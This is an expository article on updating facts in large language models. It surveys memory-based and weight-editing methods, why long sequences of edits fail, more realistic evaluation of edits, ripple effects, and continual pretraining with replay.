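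Some editors leave the original weights unchanged and add a memory of edits, with a rule for when to use it. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, SERAC, in which a classifier decides whether a stored edit applies to the question. If one does, a smaller second model answers with the edit included in its input; otherwise, the original model answers as before. This is close to retrieval with a relevance check, except that a separate model writes the answer when an edit applies.

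GRACE works inside a layer, where it keeps a list of entries, each with a key, a corrected output and a radius. When a question produces a key within the radius of a stored one, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that entry's corrected output. If the radius is too small, a reworded question misses the entry, but if it is too large, a question about another country's prime minister may get the answer "Burnham".

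WISE copies one of the feed-forward matrices and trains the edits into the copy. A router then uses the activations a question produces to send it through either the copy or the original. MEMOIR also adds a matrix, but each edit changes only a small set of its weights, selected by the activation pattern of the edited prompt. A later question with a similar pattern uses the same weights. If no stored pattern is similar enough, the model doesn't use the added matrix.

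A maintainer can undo an edit in SERAC or GRACE by deleting its entry, which isn't possible with edits to shared weights. However, the memory in SERAC and GRACE grows with every edit, and the system must check it for every question. WISE avoids this growth by putting many edits into the same copied weights, where they can interfere with each other. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that WISE kept the model's general abilities fairly stable in tests. After about 20,000 edits to GPT-J, WISE's success rate was 94% on true-or-false claims but only 34% on ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions.

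### Why long sequences of edits fail

News arrives bit by bit, so a maintainer would like to edit the same model every week. Repeated editing with the early methods eventually ruins the model.

The two-number table shows one reason. After the ROME edit, the key $(0,1)$ wrongly returned $(0.5, 0.5)$. Suppose the maintainer notices and repairs it with a second ROME edit. The formula gives

$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0.75&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

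The key $(0,1)$ returns the right value again, but $(1,0)$ now returns $(0.25, 0.75)$ instead of $(0,1)$. The repair has undone a quarter of the first edit because $C$ describes only the original keys and does not include the edit made since. Solving for both facts together gives the matrix with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which returns exactly the right value for both keys.

The other reason is that the changes add up. Each edit adds a matrix to $W$, and unless later edits cancel earlier ones, the weights get larger. The usual measure of their size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Later layers learned to work with vectors of a certain size, so a block that adds much larger ones disrupts every answer, including answers about subjects nobody edited.

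*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the effects of editing GPT-J one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT. With both methods, scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily as edits accumulated. A single ROME edit could also disable the model. MEMIT was more robust to such edits, and models edited with it forgot just over a third as many earlier facts as those edited with ROME, but fewer of its edits succeeded when first made.

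Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive how large the norm can get after $t$ edits. The answer depends on what each edit takes into account:

| Each edit takes into account | Example | Largest possible growth of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original keys | MEMIT, one edit at a time | In proportion to $t$ |
| The original keys and those of earlier edits | AlphaEdit | In proportion to $\log t$ |
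| The best joint solution for all edits so far | MEMIT, all edits in one batch | Stays below a fixed limit |

These are worst cases, and they assume that the keys and the gaps to be closed stay within fixed limits. Near a collapse, both can grow with the weights, and the norm then grows faster than the table suggests. In experiments with up to 10,000 edits made one at a time, the methods ranked in the same order. Those that ignored earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred, while those that took them into account lasted for thousands. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after 2,000 edits, whereas a single batch of 10,000 still worked.

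### Matching the batch result one edit at a time

Liu and colleagues then show how to get the batch result from edits that arrive singly. Their rule can be written as

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda\,(v - W_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda\, kk^\top,$$

where $W_j$ is the matrix after $j$ edits, $k$ and $v$ are the next key and value, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to new facts. The matrix $A$ starts as a multiple of $C$ and accumulates every edited key, so the program does not have to store the edits themselves. Statisticians use the same rule to update a least-squares fit when new data come in. For the match to be exact, $k$ and $v$ must come from a saved copy of the original model, because otherwise they drift as the edits accumulate.

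The guarantee applies to a single layer, or to several layers edited independently. In MEMIT, changing one layer affects the keys in the next, so the match is only approximate. Rounding errors can also build up.

After 10,000 single edits with the MEMIT version of this method, Qwen3-8B, an open model, still gave 91.3% of the new answers on CounterFact, the set of false statements that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. The norms of the edited layers rose, but not dramatically.

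The same run did much worse on other measures, which shows that a model can remain stable after editing even if its other facts are not intact. Reworded prompts produced the new answer only 49% of the time. Locality, the extent to which unrelated answers stayed the same, was 8.8%. It was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the later edits did little further harm.

### UltraEdit and lifelong normalisation

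UltraEdit avoids the slow steps of identifying a subject, searching for a value and estimating $C$ from a large sample of text. For each edit, Gu and colleagues run the model once forwards and once backwards. The forward pass gives a hidden state $h$ at the position of the answer. The backward pass gives a gradient $g$, which shows how the layer's output should change to make the answer more likely.

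The program then normalises both. It subtracts the average over all edits so far and divides by their standard deviation, and it updates these statistics with every new batch. With $\tilde h$ and $\tilde g$ as the normalised vectors, the intended change for one edit is $-\eta \lVert \tilde h \rVert^2 \tilde g$, where $\eta$ sets the overall strength. The program stacks the hidden states as rows of a matrix $H$ and the intended changes as rows of $U$, and computes the weight change in one step:

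$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top U.$$

This resembles the MEMIT formula, but with the identity matrix $I$ in place of $C$ and with rows and columns swapped. The researchers argue that normalising makes up for the missing information about old keys.

UltraEdit was more than seven times as fast as the previous best method and used less than a quarter of the memory, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough to edit a model with seven billion weights. For the largest test, the researchers generated over two million questions from Wikidata facts. After two million edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 83.5% of the time, and 79.1% of the time when the question was reworded.

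They tested the model's answers for two million edits but checked its general abilities only up to 20,000 edits, where they found almost no change. They say that cost kept them from going further, so it is not known whether the model would keep those abilities after two million edits.

In the researchers' own tests with 20,000 edits, removing the normalisation cut the average success rate from 84.5% to 36.2%. Keeping it but freezing the statistics cut the rate to 1.1%. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why the normalisation matters so much. They call the technique lifelong normalisation and found it in several editors that keep working over long sequences of edits. In one experiment, the second half of a sequence worked better when the first half had been applied before it than when it was applied alone. The opposite happens with ROME.

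They explain this as a feedback loop. Each batch improves the estimate of what a typical gradient looks like. A better estimate limits the size of the changes and makes them nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions, so they interfere less. Smaller changes also shift the gradients less, which makes the next estimate easier. Their own editor, StableEdit, uses this loop by running some warm-up edits first. It also removes correlations between the gradient's components, whereas UltraEdit only rescales each one.

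The proof assumes that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients shift less and less over time. The researchers checked the assumption about gradients indirectly, and their estimates did stabilize. The assumption about edits fits news poorly, because a change of government brings dozens of related updates in one week, and the next week's may all concern company mergers. A maintainer would need to test the method on edits in the order they arrive.

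### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editor

Papers on editing usually include fine-tuning, which is further training on the new facts, as a weak baseline that overwrites old knowledge. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced its poor results to how earlier researchers had run it. Those researchers had trained the model on one fact until it learned that fact, then moved on to the next without returning to it. Normal training goes through all the facts several times and uses several examples in each step.

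Changing only the order of training raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method on 1,000 ZsRE facts from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 8B, and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. The same change raised AdaLoRA's success rate on Llama from 3.8% to 90.5%. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training on several examples at a time then reduced the damage to general abilities.

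The researchers also tried fine-tuning different parts of the models. Nearly any part of any layer could learn the new facts, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues had found for ROME. The parts differed in how well reworded questions worked and in how much else suffered. The method they settled on, LocFT-BF, usually trains one matrix in one layer. These are their results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 ZsRE edits, where general ability is an average over five tests:

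| Method | New answer given | Reworded question | General ability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 57.3% | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 12.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% | 0.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 0.3 |

UltraEdit does far worse here than in its own paper, which reports about 90% for the same model and question set after 20,000 edits. The scoring probably explains part of the gap. Yang, Tang and colleagues made the models write out the whole answer, whereas the usual test supplies the earlier words of the correct answer and checks only the next one. They also found that general ability fell sharply with UltraEdit beyond 20,000 edits, the range Gu and colleagues had not tested.

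LocFT-BF also worked on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. After 100,000 edits, 99.8% of the new answers were right, and general ability had dropped only from 64.8% to 62.5%. When the questions were reworded, 57.6% of the answers were right. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figure for reworded questions on CounterFact was just 11.8%, although training on more varied wordings improved the results. The main scores show that the model could still do arithmetic and translate, but they leave out locality, which measures whether facts close to the edited ones changed.

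The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because LocFT-BF trains on the whole list of edits repeatedly, while a sequential editor applies each one once. That is a reason for a maintainer who can keep the list to use fine-tuning. When new facts arrive, the maintainer adds them and trains on the full list again. At the speed in the table, a list of 100,000 edits would take between seven and eight hours, so it makes sense to collect updates for a while before each run. A maintainer who also keeps the original weights can withdraw a fact that turns out to be false by removing it from the list and repeating the training from those weights.

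## Testing what a weight edit changed

The success rate in a paper on editing usually shows how often a model gives the new answer to the question the editor trained on. A model can pass that test and still fail in ordinary use. Suppose a maintainer has changed the stored prime minister of the United Kingdom from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham. A fuller set of tests would look like this:

| Test | Example | Result that passes |
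|---|---|---|
| Edited question | "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" | Andy Burnham |
| Paraphrase | "Who runs the British government?" | Andy Burnham |
| Free-form answer | "Write two sentences about Britain's prime minister." | Names Burnham and doesn't contradict itself |
| Negated question | "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is not" | Anyone but Burnham |
| Consequence | "Whom did the current prime minister succeed?" | Keir Starmer |
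| Neighbour | "Who was prime minister in March 2026?" | Keir Starmer, as before |
| General ability | Arithmetic, translation | Same scores as before |

Papers on editing call the first two tests "reliability" and "generalization", the test of consequences "portability", and the test of neighbours "locality". *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms formally.

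Testers need to choose carefully which consequences of an edit to ask about. "Which party does the prime minister belong to?" is a poor test of the change from Starmer to Burnham, because both are Labour and the unedited model would pass. Running every test on the unedited model as well identifies questions like this.

### Letting the model write the answer

Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer and checks only the next one. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the program checks at each position $t$ whether

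$$\arg\max_w \, p(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t,$$

and the score is the share of positions where this holds. In real use the model has to continue from its own words, including any wrong ones.

Suppose the edit has failed and the model would still answer "Keir Starmer". The program marks the first word wrong and then supplies "Andy". The model may well continue with "Burnham", because its training data covered him as mayor of Greater Manchester. If it does, and each name is one token, the failed edit scores 50%.

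Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such help matters. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and edited models to correct the answers they got wrong. Six editing methods, making one edit at a time, averaged a 38.5% success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

They then changed the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 8B. Put in order, their results show where the success goes:

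| Test conditions, each added to those above | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A second model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

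Removing teacher forcing lowers edited models' scores by 8 to 25 percentage points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowers them even more, because the usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and so misses any errors that would have followed. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

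When the same researchers made 1,000 edits in sequence, fine-tuning still succeeded 40.5% of the time under realistic scoring, while the other editors averaged only about 3%. These results don't apply to every editor, since the later fine-tuning method LocFT-BF did far better when the model had to write out its answers.

The choice of scoring can change which editor looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared MEMIT with placing the new facts in the prompt, using GPT-J and CounterFact. MEMIT scored higher (86.6% to 79.4%) when the test only compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, but lower (46.2% to 51.1%) when the model had to write its answer.

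Searching the written answer for the expected words can produce a false success when those words appear for an unrelated reason. Asked to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one model wrote about the Italian Parliament and then added that he was born in Rome. The program counted this as a success because the expected answer was Rome. Such accidental matches are more likely in longer answers.

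### "Is" and "is not"

All these tests check whether a model produces the new answer, but none penalises it for giving that answer where it is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added tests that do. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model then had to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would be the wrong answer.

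On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT completed the ordinary sentence with the new answer 98.2% of the time and the negated sentence with that same answer 69.4% of the time. On ZsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. The researchers also tried editing in negated statements, such as that a woman's mother tongue is not English. After these edits, the model completed the ordinary CounterFact sentence with the answer the edit had denied 81.5% of the time.

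These editors attach the new value to the last token of the subject's name, which helps explain the result. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore pushes the output towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can take account of the "not". Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, a small, meaningless change to an input that makes a model give a chosen wrong output.

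However, their conclusion that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On the WikiCounterfact dataset, the MEMIT-edited Llama gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated questions. They also report no results for unedited models on the negated sentences. "English" is a natural way to finish "her mother language is not", so some of the apparent failures may not be due to editing.

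A second test avoids that problem by having the model judge whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama answered "true" for 64.6% of the new facts and Qwen2.5-7B for only 37.3%, though Qwen had produced 93.4% of the new answers when completing sentences. The true-or-false figures exclude statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. Most other combinations of editor and dataset also scored much lower on this test than on sentence completion.

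A maintainer using this test should include statements that are now false, such as "Keir Starmer is the prime minister", because a model that called every statement true after the edit would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Measuring what stayed the same

Locality seems easier to test because the right answer is whatever the model said before the edit, but the usual tests compare the edited model with an answer key. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) checked 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE against the unedited Llama 3 8B. Only about 33% of the keys matched what the model knew. Teacher forcing made this hard to see, because the model scored 40.6% on the facts it knew and 37.6% on those it didn't. Once the program has supplied "Massachusetts", for example, the model can easily guess "Institute of Technology" whatever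 the question was.

MEMIT's protection of old facts was then weakened in steps, by a factor of 10,000 in all. The resulting damage should have lowered the locality score, but the teacher-forced score on ZsRE rose from 39.4% to 42.9%. The other common locality score, used in the original tests of ROME, measures how often the model still prefers the old answer to the new one for a similar subject. On CounterFact, it fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%.

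Their alternative needs no answer key. It takes the $k$ tokens that the model considers most likely to come next after the question, before and after editing, and measures the overlap:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k^{\text{before}} \cap S_k^{\text{after}}|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, the overlap is the share of questions for which the most likely next token is still the same. In the ZsRE experiment, it fell from 82.6% to 29.4% as the protection weakened. AlphaEdit had a higher teacher-forced score than MEMIT, 45.3% to 43.3%, but a lower overlap, 32.6% to 46.0%.

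The overlap covers only the start of an answer, so it can miss errors that come later. It can also fall when the model has lost nothing, for example when an answer that used to begin with "Paris" now begins with "The capital is Paris". It still works well as a quick first check for damage. To find out how serious the damage is, a maintainer can save full answers before the edit and have a person or another model check whether the new answers mean the same thing.

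### Changes that should follow

A ripple effect is a change in other facts that follows from updating one, and some of these changes are wanted. Two benchmarks made them measurable in 2023. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions, which join two or more facts. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model that has learned that Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak should also change its answer to "Who is the spouse of the British prime minister?" RippleEdits also tests other kinds of inference and includes facts that the edit should not change.

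In Pohl and colleagues' tests on MQuAKE, GPT-J answered 5.0% of the questions correctly before editing and 15.3% after MEMIT. Retrieving the new facts and placing them in the prompt gave only 21.3%, so the model's weak reasoning was part of the problem. On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than with any of the four update methods they tried. A model can score well without changing if many of a benchmark's answers should stay the same, so wanted and unwanted changes need separate scores.

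Newer editors are designed to address this criticism by changing what the model trains on. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes one that generates multi-hop questions from the edited fact and fine-tunes the model on them. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) presents CoT2Edit, which trains the model to reason step by step from edited facts. Both papers report better multi-hop results. This may be the most practical response, although it loses some of the simplicity that made editing attractive.

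### Facts that break nearby

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for unwanted ripple effects without deciding in advance where they should appear. In September 2026 the researchers published a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. A language model proposed the facts, and a program checked them against Wikidata. Facts that share an entity are one link apart. The researchers kept only questions with a single or clearly main answer, so that a changed answer would normally be wrong.

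For each update, they used LoRA to train a model to give a false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France. The training set had 150 question-and-answer pairs about the target, plus 500 on other subjects to limit side effects. Before and after the update, they asked the same questions about other facts one to five links away, up to 30 at each distance. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. Pooled over all distances, it was high in all four models:

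| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 21.3% |

In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, the figure fell with distance, from 93.9% at one link to 79.6% at two, 79.2% at three, 76.3% at four and 74.6% at five. All five are well above the 52.4% for the same model in the pooled data, and the paper doesn't explain why.

After the first link, the damage declines only slowly with distance, which looks more like general harm to the model than errors spreading along the links. If errors spread that way, facts five links away should be much safer than facts two links away. Zhang and colleagues had a set of 50 unrelated questions that could test for general harm, but the paper gives no score for it. Their marking could also inflate the measured damage, because it required an exact match with an accepted name, so an updated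 model that answered correctly in a longer sentence would be marked wrong.

In all four models, popular facts near an update flipped more often than rare ones. The researchers call a fact popular if many facts in the graph have the same answer, and the most common answer was "United States". Similar spelling explains little of the damage, since the correlation between flips and the similarity of entity names was only 0.05.

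One possible reason is that a model retrieves many well-connected facts through shared pathways, so changing one disturbs the others. In the three models the researchers examined, updates to popular facts changed the model's attention to neighbouring entities more than updates to rare facts did. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change was 0.421 for popular facts and 0.187 for rare ones. Beyond the first link the pattern was inconsistent, so this explanation remains a guess. The researchers acknowledge that the kind of fact may also matter, because popular answers are often countries, and answers to questions about countries may be easily disrupted for some other reason.

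The evidence that updates to popular facts also do more damage to other facts is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that this pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, but in the experiment by distance on that model, updates to rare facts flipped an average of 85.1% of their neighbours, compared with 80.5% for updates to popular facts.

Their remedy, PopAnchor, is a form of replay. During the update, it penalises the model for changing its output on a small set of questions with popular answers. In Qwen3.5-9B it lowered the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%, while using randomly chosen questions instead lowered it to 74.7%. In Gemma, it lowered the flip rate after a batch of 100 CounterFact edits from 76.5% to 55.7%, which is still far too high for a deployed model.

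True updates may do less harm than false ones. "The capital of France is Lyon" conflicts with many things a model has learned about Paris. "Andy Burnham is prime minister" conflicts mainly with one older fact, and it fits what the model already knows about Burnham as a Labour politician. Training on 150 versions of a falsehood might also teach a model to answer other questions falsely. Repeating the experiment with facts that have changed would show how much of the damage comes from training on false answers.

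### When the model reasons first

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can bring back the old fact. A model edited to name Burnham as prime minister could reason that Starmer won the 2024 election, that Britain hasn't held a general election since, and that Starmer must therefore still be in office. Ren and colleagues found that edits worked less well in text-based reasoning models, whose reasoning sometimes reverted to the outdated fact or included a made-up explanation for the new one.

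In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model that also reads images and normally puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. After edits by fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of its outputs kept that format. The edited model still scored nearly perfectly under teacher forcing, because that test never lets the model reason.

In other cases the model still reasoned after the edit, but its reasoning contradicted the edit. One edit labelled a photograph of the central library at Mexico's national university as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library and rejected the label. This is weak evidence about true updates, since the photograph showed that the edit was wrong. The loss of format is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on a conflict between the edit and the image. A maintainer should test an edited reasoning model with its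 reasoning switched on and read some of what it writes.

### After further training

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job after updating its facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits survive this in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method. Most edits weakened, even though the new training was unrelated to the edited facts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, for example, LoRA training on common-sense questions cut the edits' success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%. The effect varied greatly between models. Full fine-tuning hardly affected 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J but cut their success rate from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2.

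AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores facts in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without penalty. That explanation is hard to reconcile with another result, though the two papers tested different models. *FisherEdit* reports that switching off AlphaEdit's projection made almost no difference to Llama 3 8B.

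When further training weakens an edit, the model may switch to a third answer instead of returning to the original one. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple, rather than Microsoft, as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2%. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%. Across their 50 edits, the model's answers mostly shifted to related names like this one. Facts from pretraining held up better, even though the model had initially given them lower probabilities than the edits. Wen and Zhang suggest this is because the model had learned those facts from many different wordings.

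The two studies disagree about whether freezing layers protects edits during later fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang found that edits survived much better when they froze the edited layer and trained only layers far from it. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training all of them. This may be because Wen and Zhang tested single edits in one layer, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread large batches of edits over several. Freezing layers is therefore not a reliable way to protect edits in general. It is safer to finish other fine-tuning before editing, and to repeat the whole set of tests after any later training.

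## Updating by further training or full retraining

Further training uses ordinary documents, so nobody has to reduce each piece of news to a single fact, as weight editing requires. A few thousand pages about Andy Burnham's appointment can teach a model the prime minister's name, his previous job and whom he replaced. But every training step changes weights that also encode the model's other knowledge. A maintainer has to choose the new text, how much old text to mix in, the learning rate and which weights to train, and then train the model to behave as an assistant again.

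### Choosing the new text

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, each with one to eight billion weights. They trained each model on text from FineWeb-Edu, a set of Common Crawl pages filtered to favour educational material, using only crawls from after the model's cutoff, up to June 2025.

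A strict quality filter left 6 billion tokens and a looser one left 40 billion. In two of the three models compared, the smaller set worked just as well, and in the third the larger set worked slightly better. Training for seven passes over the smaller set made almost no difference. In the two models tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run, so short runs on good text may be enough. But an educational filter discards commercial and entertainment pages, so it would be a poor choice if users mostly ask about company directors or football transfers.

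Removing duplicates from training data can also remove updates. A new copy of a page may differ from last year's only in the name of a minister, and software that compares pages across months may discard the new copy as a duplicate. For this reason, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, removed duplicates only within each month's data.

### How much old text to replay

TiC-LM, which Li built with colleagues at Apple, simulates eleven years of updates using 114 Common Crawl releases of web text, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it with each later month in turn. Their larger run used 440 billion tokens in total, which left about 2.9 billion for each update.

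Replay means spending part of that budget on older text. If $B$ is the budget for month $t$ and $\alpha$ is the share for new text, the current month supplies $\alpha B$ tokens and each earlier month supplies

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}.$$

At month 101, with $\alpha = 1/2$, the new month supplies 1.46 billion tokens and each of the 100 earlier months supplies 14.6 million. With $\alpha = 1/t$, every month supplies about 29 million tokens. This is about twice as much text from each earlier month but only about a fiftieth as much from the new month, whose share keeps shrinking as more months are added.

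The researchers measured perplexity on web pages they had kept out of training, relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months together. In percentages, where lower is better, the results for the 440-billion-token runs were:

| Training | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the newest month |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Equal share for every month | +0.1% | +4.5% |
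| Half for the new month | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half for the new month, with falling learning rate | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Seven models retrained from scratch | −0.3% | +3.8% |

The bottom row shows the alternative to continual updating, which is to train a new model from scratch roughly every two years and use it until the next one is ready. Training those seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continual run. The continual run with a falling learning rate nearly matched the retrained models on older pages. It beat them on new pages because a retrained model could be almost two years old when tested.

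Continual training saves compute only if the maintainer needs a current model all the time. The last of the seven models trained from scratch used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run. When the researchers limited the continual run to 220 billion tokens as well, it did worse than the retrained series on both old and new pages. A maintainer who needed only one model, in July 2024, would have done better to train it from scratch.

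### Why replay helps some subjects and hurts others

The same researchers tested the models on documentation for two software libraries. For NumPy, which dates from 1995, replay cut the excess perplexity on documentation from the model's own period from 7.3% to 3.9%. For PyTorch, which came out in 2016, the model without replay matched the reference model, while giving every month an equal share of the training data made it 12.6% worse.

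Whether replaying old crawls helps depends on how much they contain about the subject. Early crawls contain plenty about NumPy, and without replay the model gradually loses that knowledge. Crawls from before PyTorch's release contain nothing about it, so replaying them uses up tokens that could have gone to current pages. Results on mathematics questions were similar to those for NumPy, and results on Stack Overflow programming questions were similar to those for PyTorch.

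Replay can also reteach outdated facts. Web pages from 2025 call Keir Starmer the prime minister, and training on many of them during an update reinforces the old answer. Putting a date at the top of each training document might help the model distinguish the two periods, and Li and colleagues list this among the ideas to try.

Lasting facts seem to need less replay. On Wikipedia passages that had not changed, models without replay stayed competitive, and their scores often peaked years after the matching crawl, presumably because later pages keep repeating such facts. Some of what a model loses when it "forgets" an old crawl may therefore be the formatting and subject mix of its pages. All the tests that changed over time used perplexity, because the researchers struggled to find accuracy tests that gave a clear signal at this scale, so TiC-LM does not show how many facts a model gained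 or lost.

### Learning rate and LoRA

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model learns little, and if it is too high, new text overwrites old knowledge. For TiC-LM's monthly updates, the best peak rate was a thirtieth of the rate in the first round of training.

Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B at nine learning rates. Its score on news questions peaked at about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while its average on thirteen general tests was still rising at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. They conclude that no single rate is best for both.

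Their detailed results make that conflict look less general. Three of the thirteen tests account for the whole rise in the average, while the arithmetic score fell from 55% to 47%. On one of the three, a test of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 38% to 62%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

The best learning rate also differs between models. Öncel and colleagues recommend about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ when factual recall matters most, but OLMo2-1B did much better at $10^{-6}$ than at $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, where it finished slightly below its starting score. A maintainer should try several rates in short runs before starting a long one.

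Training every weight may be unnecessary. LoRA, which trains added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, came close to full training when the matrices had a rank of 128 or more. On questions about events after the cutoff, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 0.484 to 0.534 with LoRA and to 0.540 with full training. LoRA saved memory but not time, since the text still has to pass through the whole model. The maintainer can also withdraw a bad update by removing the added matrices.

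### Does the model forget?

Öncel and colleagues say their updates caused no catastrophic forgetting. On Daily Oracle, the benchmark of questions written from daily news, macro-averaged F1 rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cutoff and 0.027 for earlier ones, and five of the six models improved in each case.

An average can rise while many individual answers get worse. The researchers therefore counted the answers that changed, as a share of all questions:

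| Model and questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, true-or-false, after cutoff | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| OLMo2-7B, true-or-false, before cutoff | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| OLMo2-7B, multiple choice, before cutoff | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple choice, before cutoff | 8.2% | 10.8% |

In the top row, OLMo2-7B lost about a quarter of the answers it originally had right, but many of those were probably lucky guesses. It started with only about 54% right, which is close to what guessing would give, and it can hardly have forgotten events it had never read about.

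Multiple-choice questions about earlier events are a better test, since a guess is right only a quarter of the time. There OLMo2-7B lost about one in nine of its correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than it gained. So "no catastrophic forgetting" is fair as a description of the averages, but it does not mean that a particular fact is safe. Anyone with facts that must survive, such as drug doses, should test them individually. (The exact rates need some caution. The table of changes implies that OLMo2-7B gained 12.2 percentage points on the later true-or-false questions, but the paper's accuracy table shows a gain of 9.)

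The new text probably limited the forgetting, because about 60–70% of the web addresses in these crawls had appeared in earlier ones, so training on them unintentionally repeated old pages. A company that trains only on its own new documents doesn't have this protection. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrievable Gradients* that plain continued training on documents lowered a small Llama model's average score on nine question sets from 31.4 to 29.6, and a larger one's from 44.2 to 40.9.

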